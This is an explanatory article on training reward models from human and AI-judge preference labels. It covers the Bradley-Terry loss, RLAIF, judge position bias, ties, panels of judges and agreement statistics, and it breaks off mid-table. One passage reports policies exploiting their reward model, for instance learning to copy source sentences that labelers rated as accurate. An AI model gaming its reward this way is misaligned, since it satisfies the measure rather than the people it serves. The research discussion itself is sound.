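# Training Reward Models on AI-Judged and Human-Labeled Preferences

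## Reward models and where their preference labels come from

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number, a score meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers use the score to train or steer the policy, the language model that users eventually talk to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model supplies those choices or, in some versions, the reward itself.

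Reward models learn to score responses because nobody can write down a rule for what makes a response good. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) contrasts a question about who is president, which has a right answer, with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Two chatbots each wrote him a passable poem, and no rule decides which is better. Training a model to imitate human writing doesn't solve this problem. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the usual training objective rewards a model for matching human-written text word by word, and doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a slightly different synonym. People can, however, compare two responses and choose the one they prefer.

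### From a comparison to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses written by one or more language models, and a label marking the better response. The labeler may be a person (an annotator) or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to compare or score responses.

Labelers choose between responses instead of grading them because fine distinctions are hard to grade consistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* when they first asked people for absolute numbers. Experiments on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives much the same justification.

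The reward model is usually a language model with one part added. Stiennon and colleagues added a small linear layer to a model that could already write summaries. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number. Training then adjusts the weights so that the preferred summary in each pair tends to get a higher number than the other.

How much higher depends on the Bradley-Terry model, the rule that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

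$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing, on average over the preference pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response labeled the winner and $y_l$ the loser.

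Suppose the reward model gives the winner a score of 2.3 and the loser 1.3. The gap is 1.0, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the winner, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.31.

| Score of winner minus score of loser | Predicted preference for the winner | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
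| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score means little on its own, and the loss does not determine how scores for different prompts compare. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

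The formula also accounts for disagreement among annotators. If 73 of a hundred annotators chose the first response in the pair above, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1.0. A fitted gap is therefore an estimate of how a population of labelers would split, and it depends on which population is used. An AI judge can report a split directly as a soft label, such as a probability of 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on soft labels with the matching cross-entropy loss. For a 0.6 label, that loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.41.

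### Putting the score to work

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing any weights. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the responses they kept, Lambert calls the procedure rejection sampling. Successful versions of rejection sampling have drawn ten to thirty or more responses per prompt.

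Reinforcement learning goes further. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimization algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Ziegler and colleagues ran this loop over two million responses. They did not maximize the raw score, though, but

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

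where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become much more probable than it was at the start loses reward. The penalty is there because the reward model has seen labels only for certain kinds of text, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from them.

Both methods search for high-scoring responses, so they also find ones that the reward model overrates. Ziegler and colleagues' summarization policies, for example, learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and some labelers seem to have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The policies probably learned to copy because of this shortcut. Where labels come from matters mainly because training pushes the policy toward whatever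 the labelers' judgments reward most, not just toward an average of those judgments.

(Developers can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves.)

### Pairwise accuracy

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs held out from training in which the model gives the higher score to the response labeled as preferred. Random guessing would have an accuracy of about 50%.

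A reward model can't score perfectly when labelers disagree, but it can match a labeler's preferences more often than another labeler would. Suppose 85% of people prefer response A. Two people picked at random will agree about 75% of the time, while a model that always scores A higher will agree with a random person 85% of the time.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on whose labels it is tested on. Lee and colleagues trained some reward models on human labels and others on AI labels, then tested both kinds on held-out human labels. The models trained on human labels were more accurate on summarization (79.3% against 74.2%), helpful dialogue (76.0% against 67.8%) and harmless dialogue (72.1% against 69.7%). Lee and colleagues found this natural because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. Held-out AI labels would presumably have favored the models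 trained on AI labels.

Higher reward model accuracy also does not guarantee a better policy. In the same study, two prompts for the judge produced two sets of AI labels for summarization, and reward models trained on them reached 77.9% and 74.2% accuracy. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. This is a single comparison of two policies, so the result may not generalize.

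### Human labels first, then AI labels

Researchers had used human comparisons to train agents in Atari games before Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four texts. About 5,000 such choices were enough to change the style of the model's writing, and the summarization experiments used 60,000. People often disagreed about which of four summaries was best. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their hired labelers 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

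Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into fixing this. They switched to having labelers compare pairs of summaries, gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement throughout. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times its size. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the same approach to general instructions, with 33,000 prompts for its reward model, and ChatGPT followed with nearly the same methods.

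The term RLAIF dates from 2022, when *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues) used AI labels for harmlessness. The pipeline stays the same except that an AI judge does the labeling. The main attraction is price, since Lambert puts a human label at a dollar or more in 2026 and an AI label at under a cent, but speed may matter as much. When developers change their minds about what a good response is, they can rewrite the judge's instructions and relabel everything without hiring and training annotators again.

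Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that AI preferences have also drawn interest because people will find it hard to evaluate the output of systems that surpass them. But a task that is hard for people to judge may also be hard for an AI judge. The argument therefore depends on a premise that Bai and colleagues stated openly: the supervising model has to keep pace with the model it supervises and stay aligned with what its developers intend.

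### Three jobs for an AI judge

AI judges do three different jobs, and it is easy to quote evidence about one as if it settled another.

An AI judge can label a set of preference pairs once, before reinforcement learning begins, to train a reward model that then does all the scoring. Lee and colleagues call this a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's judgments. Because the judge doesn't run during reinforcement learning, developers can practically use a very large one.

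A judge can also give rewards directly during training, without a separate reward model. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the judge rated each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each number. This avoids the problem that fitted reward models become less reliable as the policy's responses drift away from those in their training data, but it requires a call to the judge for every response the policy writes.

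Finally, a judge can evaluate finished models. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, for instance, it compares two assistants' answers to a question and picks a winner or declares a tie. Developers don't train models on these verdicts, although they may well use them to choose between models.

A single project often uses a language model for all three jobs. Lee and colleagues used a judge to label pairs and, in separate runs, to give direct rewards. They also had a language model help choose which saved version of each policy to keep, before human evaluators made the final comparison. But a judge accurate enough for one job may not be accurate enough for another. It may rank two chatbots correctly over several hundred questions and still be wrong about many single pairs, because chance errors cancel out in a ranking. The subject here is labeling data for reward models, so direct rewards and evaluation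 are discussed only where they bear on it.

### The same pairs, a different labeler

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formalizes what changes when the labeler changes but the prompts and responses stay the same. For a given prompt and two responses, a human label favors the first response with probability $g$, and the AI judge's label favors it with probability $\tilde g$. The judge is biased wherever $\tilde g$ differs from $g$.

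This definition compares probabilities, so how often single labels match can be a misleading measure of bias. If $g$ and $\tilde g$ are both 0.6, the judge has no bias on that pair, yet its label will match a person's only 52% of the time. If $\tilde g$ rises to 0.95, the judge is badly biased, but the match rate increases to 59%. The definition also uses human preference as the reference point, so a judge that catches factual errors most annotators miss counts as biased, and removing that bias may not be desirable.

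Most published comparisons of human and AI labels do not use the same response pairs for both. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred their assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm, but those labels came from earlier work and covered different responses. Their method also added a stage in which the model revised its own answers, and their reward model still used human labels for helpfulness. Comparisons between public datasets have a similar problem. UltraFeedback differs from a typical human-labeled dataset in its prompts, the models that wrote its responses, and its use of GPT-4 as the labeler, so any of these could explain why a reward model trained on it performs well. As of September 2026, Lambert knew of no study focused on the balance between human and AI labels across a broad range of tasks.

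Lee and colleagues come much closer to changing only the labeler, because they trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference pairs. The two summarization models in their accuracy comparison did start from different checkpoints, the AI-labeled one from a model already fine-tuned on summaries and the human-labeled one from the plain model. But they also ran the other combinations. The human-labeled model leads by 6.3 points when both start from the plain model and by 4.5 when both start from the fine-tuned one, so the starting point explains little of the gap. However, the AI labels were soft and the human labels were not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of soft labels from the effect of changing the labeler.

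## How an AI judge produces a preference label

An AI judge's labels depend on the language model, what the prompt asks for, and how developers turn the output into a number. Two teams can therefore give the same model the same preference pairs and get different labels.

### From prompt to verdict

Lee and colleagues built their labeling prompts from four parts. A preamble introduces the task and states the criteria. Optional examples show a text, two responses and the correct label. Then come the text and the two responses that need a label, and last a short ending such as "Preferred Summary=", so that the next token the model writes is its verdict. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

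The criteria in a judge's prompt can take a sentence or a page. Lee and colleagues' "Base" preamble is just an instruction to pick the better summary, while their "Detailed" one defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Some developers reuse the instructions they wrote for people. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, the AI judges got nearly the same guideline as the human annotators, plus at most eight labeled examples. Many prompts also contain warnings about bias. The MT-Bench judge prompt, which Lambert reprints, includes instructions to avoid position bias, ignore length and not favor certain assistant names.

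Developers can also ask the judge for written reasoning before its verdict, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Lee and colleagues did this in two calls. They first asked the model to explain which summary was better, then repeated the prompt with that explanation attached and asked for the verdict.

The simplest way to get a label is to take the verdict from the model's text, which gives a hard label that records only which response won. Lee and colleagues instead used the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "1" and "2", which also show how close the decision was.

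### One label, worked through

Suppose a judge compares summaries A and B of the same post (the numbers are invented). With A shown first, the model gives "1" a log-probability of −0.40 and "2" a log-probability of −1.50. These are probabilities of 0.67 and 0.22, and the remainder belongs to tokens that aren't verdicts. The softmax function rescales the two so that they add up to 1:

$$P(A \text{ wins} \mid A \text{ first}) = \frac{e^{-0.40}}{e^{-0.40}+e^{-1.50}} = 0.75.$$

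The second run shows B first, so "2" now stands for A. If the log-probabilities are −0.70 for "1" and −0.90 for "2", A's normalized probability is 0.45. A's average over the two runs is 0.60, so the soft label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

Say the reward model currently scores A 1.0 higher than B, which means it predicts a 73% chance that A wins. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.6\,\log 0.73 - 0.4\,\log 0.27 = 0.71.$$

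With a label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.41. The current gap is larger, so the training step narrows it, whereas a hard label for A would have widened it.

Developers who can't see token probabilities can still get a soft label by querying the judge repeatedly and using the share of verdicts for each response, or by asking the judge to state a number. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists both methods.

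Token probabilities seem to carry useful information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge's single most likely output with the probability-weighted average of its possible outputs. The average agreed with human preferences more often than the single output did in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges and several formats.

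However, written reasoning removes much of this information. When GPT-4o compared pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs with an agreed better response, the standard deviation of its verdict was 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it wrote an explanation first, the standard deviation dropped to 0.002. After writing out one line of argument, the model puts nearly all its probability on one verdict, so the soft label is almost the same as a hard one.

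### Position bias and order swapping

In the worked example, the judge favored whichever summary came first, A by 0.75 in one run and B by 0.55 in the other. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured it by counting how often a judge preferred the same position in both orders. They used three sizes of PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, to judge summaries.

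| PaLM 2 judge | Agreement with annotators | Same position preferred in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 62.7% | 56% |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| Large | 78.0% | 18% |

The smallest model did worse than a judge choosing at random, which would pick the same position in both runs half the time. The direction of the bias also differed between models. When the large model picked the same position in both runs, it chose the first summary 94% of the time, while the small and extra-small models chose the second 91% and 99% of the time.

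Position matters most when two responses are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). An early test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used such hard cases, since both answers to each question came from the same model. When the two answers were swapped, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same 65.0% of the time and Claude-v1's only 23.8%. GPT-4's prompt already contained the warning about position, so the warning was not enough to prevent the bias.

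Newer judges show less position bias on average, but it persists. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first response's win rate across both orders was from 50% for 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It can vary widely between models from the same developer, as Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 12.5 points. This measure captures only the net lean, so a judge whose verdicts flip about equally in both directions can look unbiased. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the pairs of summaries for which a judge's verdict depended on order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs, and it chose the second response both times for 794 of them and the first both times for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs, and its flips were more evenly split.

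A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the options isn't necessarily guessing. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges had to tell an original machine learning study design from a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 often picked the original in one order but not the other. In those cases, its explanation for the correct verdict identified the flaw 92% of the time. Position seems to have affected whether the model noticed the flaw.

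Averaging the judge's preferences over both response orders keeps position from favoring either response, but the averaged label contains no information about quality if the judge chose by position alone. A judge that always chose the first response with full confidence would label every pair 0.5, and the reward model would learn only to give the two responses equal scores.

### Comparing, scoring and ranking

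A judge can compare two responses directly or score each one separately, often from 1 to 10. With separate scores, the response with the higher score becomes the winner. Developers may ask for one overall score or a score for each aspect. UltraFeedback uses four aspects. A judge can also rank several responses in one prompt.

These formats require different numbers of judge calls. Comparing six responses in pairs takes 30 calls if the judge sees each of the 15 pairs in both orders. Scoring them takes six calls, and ranking them takes one. Rankings have their own order effects, though these can be small. When the judges in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranked five responses at a time, a response's chance of first place varied between 17.9% and 22.4% depending on its position in the list. The researchers then shuffled the order for every call.

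There is conflicting evidence on which format agrees best with people. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had ten AI judges label about 1,000 human-labeled pairs per task in both formats. Scoring agreed with people more often in all 28 comparisons they could make.

| Judge and task | Scoring each response | Comparing the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, summaries | 79.3% | 72.8% |
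| Llama 3.1 405B, helpfulness | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4, summaries | 76.1% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4, helpfulness | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4, harmlessness | 79.1% | 55.6% |

Their counting method puts comparisons at a disadvantage. They took a verdict from each order of the responses and averaged the two agreement rates, so a pair whose verdict flipped counted as half right. If they had averaged the probabilities first, as Lee and colleagues did, the more confident run would have decided such a pair. On harmlessness, GPT-4 was oddly close to chance at comparing responses that it could score well, so the comparison prompt may have been the problem.

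Wang and colleagues combined the two orders and found that the better method depended on the judge. GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench by comparing pairs and 88.0% by scoring. Llama 3.1 8B did better by scoring, reaching 79.3%, compared with 74.2% for its best comparison prompt. Comparing pairs looks at least as good as scoring for a strong judge shown both orders, but scoring is probably better for a small judge or one shown each pair only once.

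Style may also sway scores less than it sways comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the response a judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, then had the judge evaluate the pair again. The preference flipped in about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of scored pairs. They ran the comparisons in both orders, so position doesn't explain the gap. But scoring might flip less partly because it is less sensitive to any difference between responses.

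### Ties

The two formats differ most on ties. Tripathi and colleagues also built pairs of equal quality, in which both responses followed every formatting instruction but one had a more appealing style. Their four judges gave equal scores to 85–93% of these pairs, but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons, even though the prompt offered that option. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in two small OpenAI models. The models gave two sets of answers average scores that didn't differ significantly, but still picked winners in direct comparisons, and those winners often changed when the researchers repeated the question.

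The Bradley-Terry loss has no separate outcome for a tie. Developers can drop a tied pair or train on it with a label of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. Zheng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie whenever the verdict changed after the order of the responses was swapped. This is cautious, but it discards the strength of each preference. For the pair in the worked example, it would give a label of 0.5 instead of 0.6.

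Many ties between whole-number scores result from rounding. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. Probability-weighted scores still favored the right response on 72% of those tied pairs, so a developer who dropped them all would lose usable labels.

### Prompts, reasoning and labeler size

Lee and colleagues compared prompts by agreement rate, the share of pairs on which the judge and the annotator give the same label. They used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. For summaries, they kept only pairs on which the annotator had been confident, so the agreement rates are probably higher than they would be on all pairs.

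| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Base, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | – | – |

Most of these differences are small. At this sample size, each figure has a standard error of around 0.7 points, though comparisons between prompts are somewhat more precise because the prompts were tested on the same pairs. On summaries, the best prompt scored 1.9 points higher than the plainest. That gain may still matter, because the two policies described earlier were trained on labels from these two prompts, and people preferred the policy trained on the labels with higher agreement.

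Adding examples to the prompt helped only on harmlessness. The researchers suspected that a badly chosen example was to blame, so they tried ten random ones on the summary task, but none beat the prompt without examples. Using eight examples lowered the score by 7.6 points.

The size of the judge mattered far more than the wording. Moving from the extra-small to the large PaLM 2 gained 15 points. The smallest models may be useless as judges. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 matched the existing labels on three preference datasets between 49.6% and 50.2% of the time, about the same as guessing.

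Asking a judge to reason before it gives a verdict has had mixed results. It helped Lee and colleagues' judge a little on summaries. It also helped GPT-4 grade math: the model accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials by default, but in 6 of 20 when it had to reason first. But when Wang and colleagues' judges gave scores, they did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Small judges that had to name a winner instead of giving scores did worse without it. Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. All of these judges predate models trained to reason at length before they answer, so the results may not apply to current ones.

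Lee and colleagues found that self-consistency, which means sampling several explanations and averaging the verdicts, lowered agreement in every setting they tried. With 16 explanations per order, agreement fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a low sampling temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and to 72.8% at the highest. They suspected that random sampling produced worse explanations. In one sample, the model attributed an invented detail to the wrong summary. If reasoning hides a judge's uncertainty, averaging should restore it. These results can't show whether the averaged probabilities were closer to how people would split, because agreement depends only on which response wins.

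Including a reference answer in the prompt helps more reliably. It cut GPT-4's math grading failures to 3 in 20. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that, on general instructions, a reference raised scoring accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% on average across 11 open models, and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But a person or a stronger model has to write the references.

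### Signals inside the judge

An AI judge can give a wrong verdict even when it has the information for a right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for preference information in open-weight judges' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer. They left the judge unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from these activations.

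Their most striking result comes from LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part makes the worse answer look better. The verdicts of 50 judges, averaged over both answer orders, matched the human label 45.6% of the time, while the probe reached 84.6%. Much of the probe's accuracy could come from relying on length, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% there. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length, position and other surface features before training the probe. It still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

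Better labels also improved a trained model. The researchers labeled LLMBar pairs once by verdict and once by probe, then used direct preference optimization to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on each set. Accuracy on 80 held-out pairs was 46.3% with verdict labels, 78.7% with probe labels, and 82.5% with human labels.

Such gains are unlikely on ordinary preference data. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, which resemble what developers label, the probe got 56.3% and the order-averaged verdict 58.2%. The probe also gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time, and it needs human labels, 256 in one set of tests. The method looks most useful where surface features mislead the judge, which developers can check beforehand by testing how well length alone predicts the human labels.

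### Panels of judges

Another way to improve labels is to let several judges vote. If nine judges made independent errors, a majority vote would be much more accurate than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by the majority of 100 annotators counted as correct.

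The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. On a second dataset the panel did clearly worse than its best member, 77.7% against 84.2%. Kohli expressed the overlap between judges as an effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

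The result also held for preference pairs, since the same panel was worth 2.0 independent votes on RewardBench. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A panel is useful only when a developer doesn't know which judge is best, since the panel scored 72.0% and its average member scored 67.5%. But the developer could identify a good judge with a few hundred human labels, and using only that judge costs a ninth as much as using the panel.

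### Judges turned into programs

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, use a language model only to write the judging rules. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs based on ten sets of criteria. Each program takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. For example, a program might measure how far the response drifts from the topic and subtract points if the text breaks off.

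Each program scores the two responses in a pair separately, so swapping their order can't change its vote. It votes for the higher-scoring response, or abstains if the difference between the scores is below a threshold. The researchers set that threshold on 500 labeled pairs, kept the most accurate programs, and combined their votes with a statistical model that estimates each program's reliability.

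On five preference datasets, the programs averaged 78.1% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the best language model tested, GPT-5 with reasoning. Huang and colleagues then used the programs to relabel 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets that came with GPT-4 labels, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each version.

| Dataset and labels | Labeling cost | Same-dataset test | RewardBench |
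|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

The models trained on program labels did better on RewardBench at about a fiftieth of the price. But all four reward models were weak, given that guessing scores 50% there. On the hard chat questions, the one trained on Prometheus pairs with program labels got 30%, well below chance. The saving is also relative to GPT-4, an old and expensive judge, and would be smaller relative to a cheap current model. The experiment does show that a reward model can learn something general from very crude labels. It is still unclear whether programs could label data for a strong reward model.

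### Measured choices and habits

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends four defenses against position bias: judging each pair in both orders, telling the judge to ignore order, using several judges, and requiring reasoning before the verdict. The evidence is stronger for some of these defenses than for others.

Judging each pair in both orders has the best support. Across Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges and eight benchmarks, averaging the two orders raised accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5%. Accuracy improved on every benchmark except LLMBar, where position bias had been partly masking a bias toward longer answers. Telling the judge to ignore position and length also helps, though it doesn't eliminate the bias. It raised accuracy from 56.8% to 61.7% in a smaller test with six judges. The evidence for using panels or requiring judges to reason is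 much weaker. Kohli's panels either barely beat their best member or did worse, and reasoning helps some judges and formats but hurts others.

Of the other choices, using a larger judge has clear support, as does providing a reference answer where one exists. Adding examples by default is mostly habit. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's verdicts were consistent after a swap 65.0% of the time without examples and 77.5% with them, but a judge can be consistent and still wrong, and examples lowered agreement on two of Lee and colleagues' three tasks. Scoring each aspect separately is also a convention so far, since none of these experiments compares it with giving a single overall score.

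The most surprising gap in the evidence is whether reward models learn more from soft labels. Soft labels capture more information from a judge, but Wang and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues never compared training on them with training on text verdicts. In the nearest test, reported in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), hard labels beat soft ones by a wide margin once the researchers had filtered the data. However, those reward models graded single steps of math solutions, and the soft labels were rough success rates from eight attempts to finish each solution, so the result is weak evidence about training on a judge's token probabilities.

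## How often AI judges agree with people

Published agreement rates between AI judges and people range from 50% to more than 90%. Much of this spread comes from how researchers count ties, which response pairs they use and whose labels they compare the judge with. Rates are comparable only if those choices match.

### Ties, hard pairs and labelers

The best-known figure comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots answer them and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they counted as experts. GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

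Both figures leave out comparisons in which either side declared a tie. The table shows how much excluding ties matters for answers to the first part of each question, and also includes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots.

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties (chance 33%) | Agreement without ties (chance 50%) | Comparisons left without ties |
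|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Two experts, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and a user, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and a user, Chatbot Arena | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude-v1 and a user, Chatbot Arena | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Dropping ties makes unreliable judges look better. If a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers, it counted as a tie, so the third column excludes the judge's most erratic verdicts. Claude-v1 looks nearly as good as GPT-4 in that column, but fewer than half of its comparisons remain.

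Agreement also depends on how different the two responses are. In the same study, GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of pairs when the two chatbots were closely matched, and on nearly all pairs when one was much better. A researcher could therefore raise a judge's agreement rate just by pairing strong models with weak ones.

Lee and colleagues compared their AI judge's 78.0% agreement with people on summaries to the 73–77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues had found between people. But the judge's figure covers only pairs on which the annotator was confident. If the human figures cover pairs regardless of confidence, the judge was tested on easier pairs.

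The type of labeler seems to have mattered less in these early tests. GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench's experts about as often as with Chatbot Arena's users, although the questions were different. The type of labeler can matter more on other tasks, since Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other far more often than with the labelers they hired.

### Cohen's kappa

Two labelers will sometimes agree by luck, and how often depends on their habits. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

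$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each labeler kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on 100 prompts. An annotator prefers the new model's response on 90 of them. An AI judge also prefers the new model on 90, but not the same 90. Both choose the new model on 82 prompts and the old model on 2, so they agree 84% of the time. By luck alone they would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$, which gives

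$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.11.$$

The judge is right that the new model is usually better, but it's almost useless for finding the exceptions. It found two of the ten that the annotator identified, and picking ten prompts at random would have found one on average.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked machine learning experts to compare research plans written by a model before and after extra training. Claude 4 Sonnet matched the majority of three experts 78.0% of the time on which plan better met the stated requirements, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.085. The experts had favored the trained model on this question 77.1% of the time, so a judge could match them about as often by always picking the trained model's plan.

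Kappa also has a weakness, since it depends on what the labels record. Suppose the developer in the example shows the responses in random order and records only whether the first or second one won. Each label comes up about half the time, so chance agreement drops to 50%, and the same 84% agreement gives a kappa of 0.68. For preference pairs in random order, kappa is the agreement rate on another scale ($2p_o - 1$). Kappa adds information beyond that rate when the labels name the winning model, or when labelers can declare ties and do so at different rates.

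(Neither measure shows whether a judge would rank several models correctly, because a judge's few errors may all favor the same model.)

### UltraFeedback's check on 400 pairs

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-4 agrees with people in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*. They drew 100 pairs from the dataset and 100 from each of three chat test sets. Three students independently labeled every pair as a win, a tie or a loss, so random guessing would produce 33% agreement.

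| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.2% | 60.8% | 59.1% | 68.6% |
| Annotator 1 | – | 58.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Annotator 2 | 58.1% | – | 55.4% | – |

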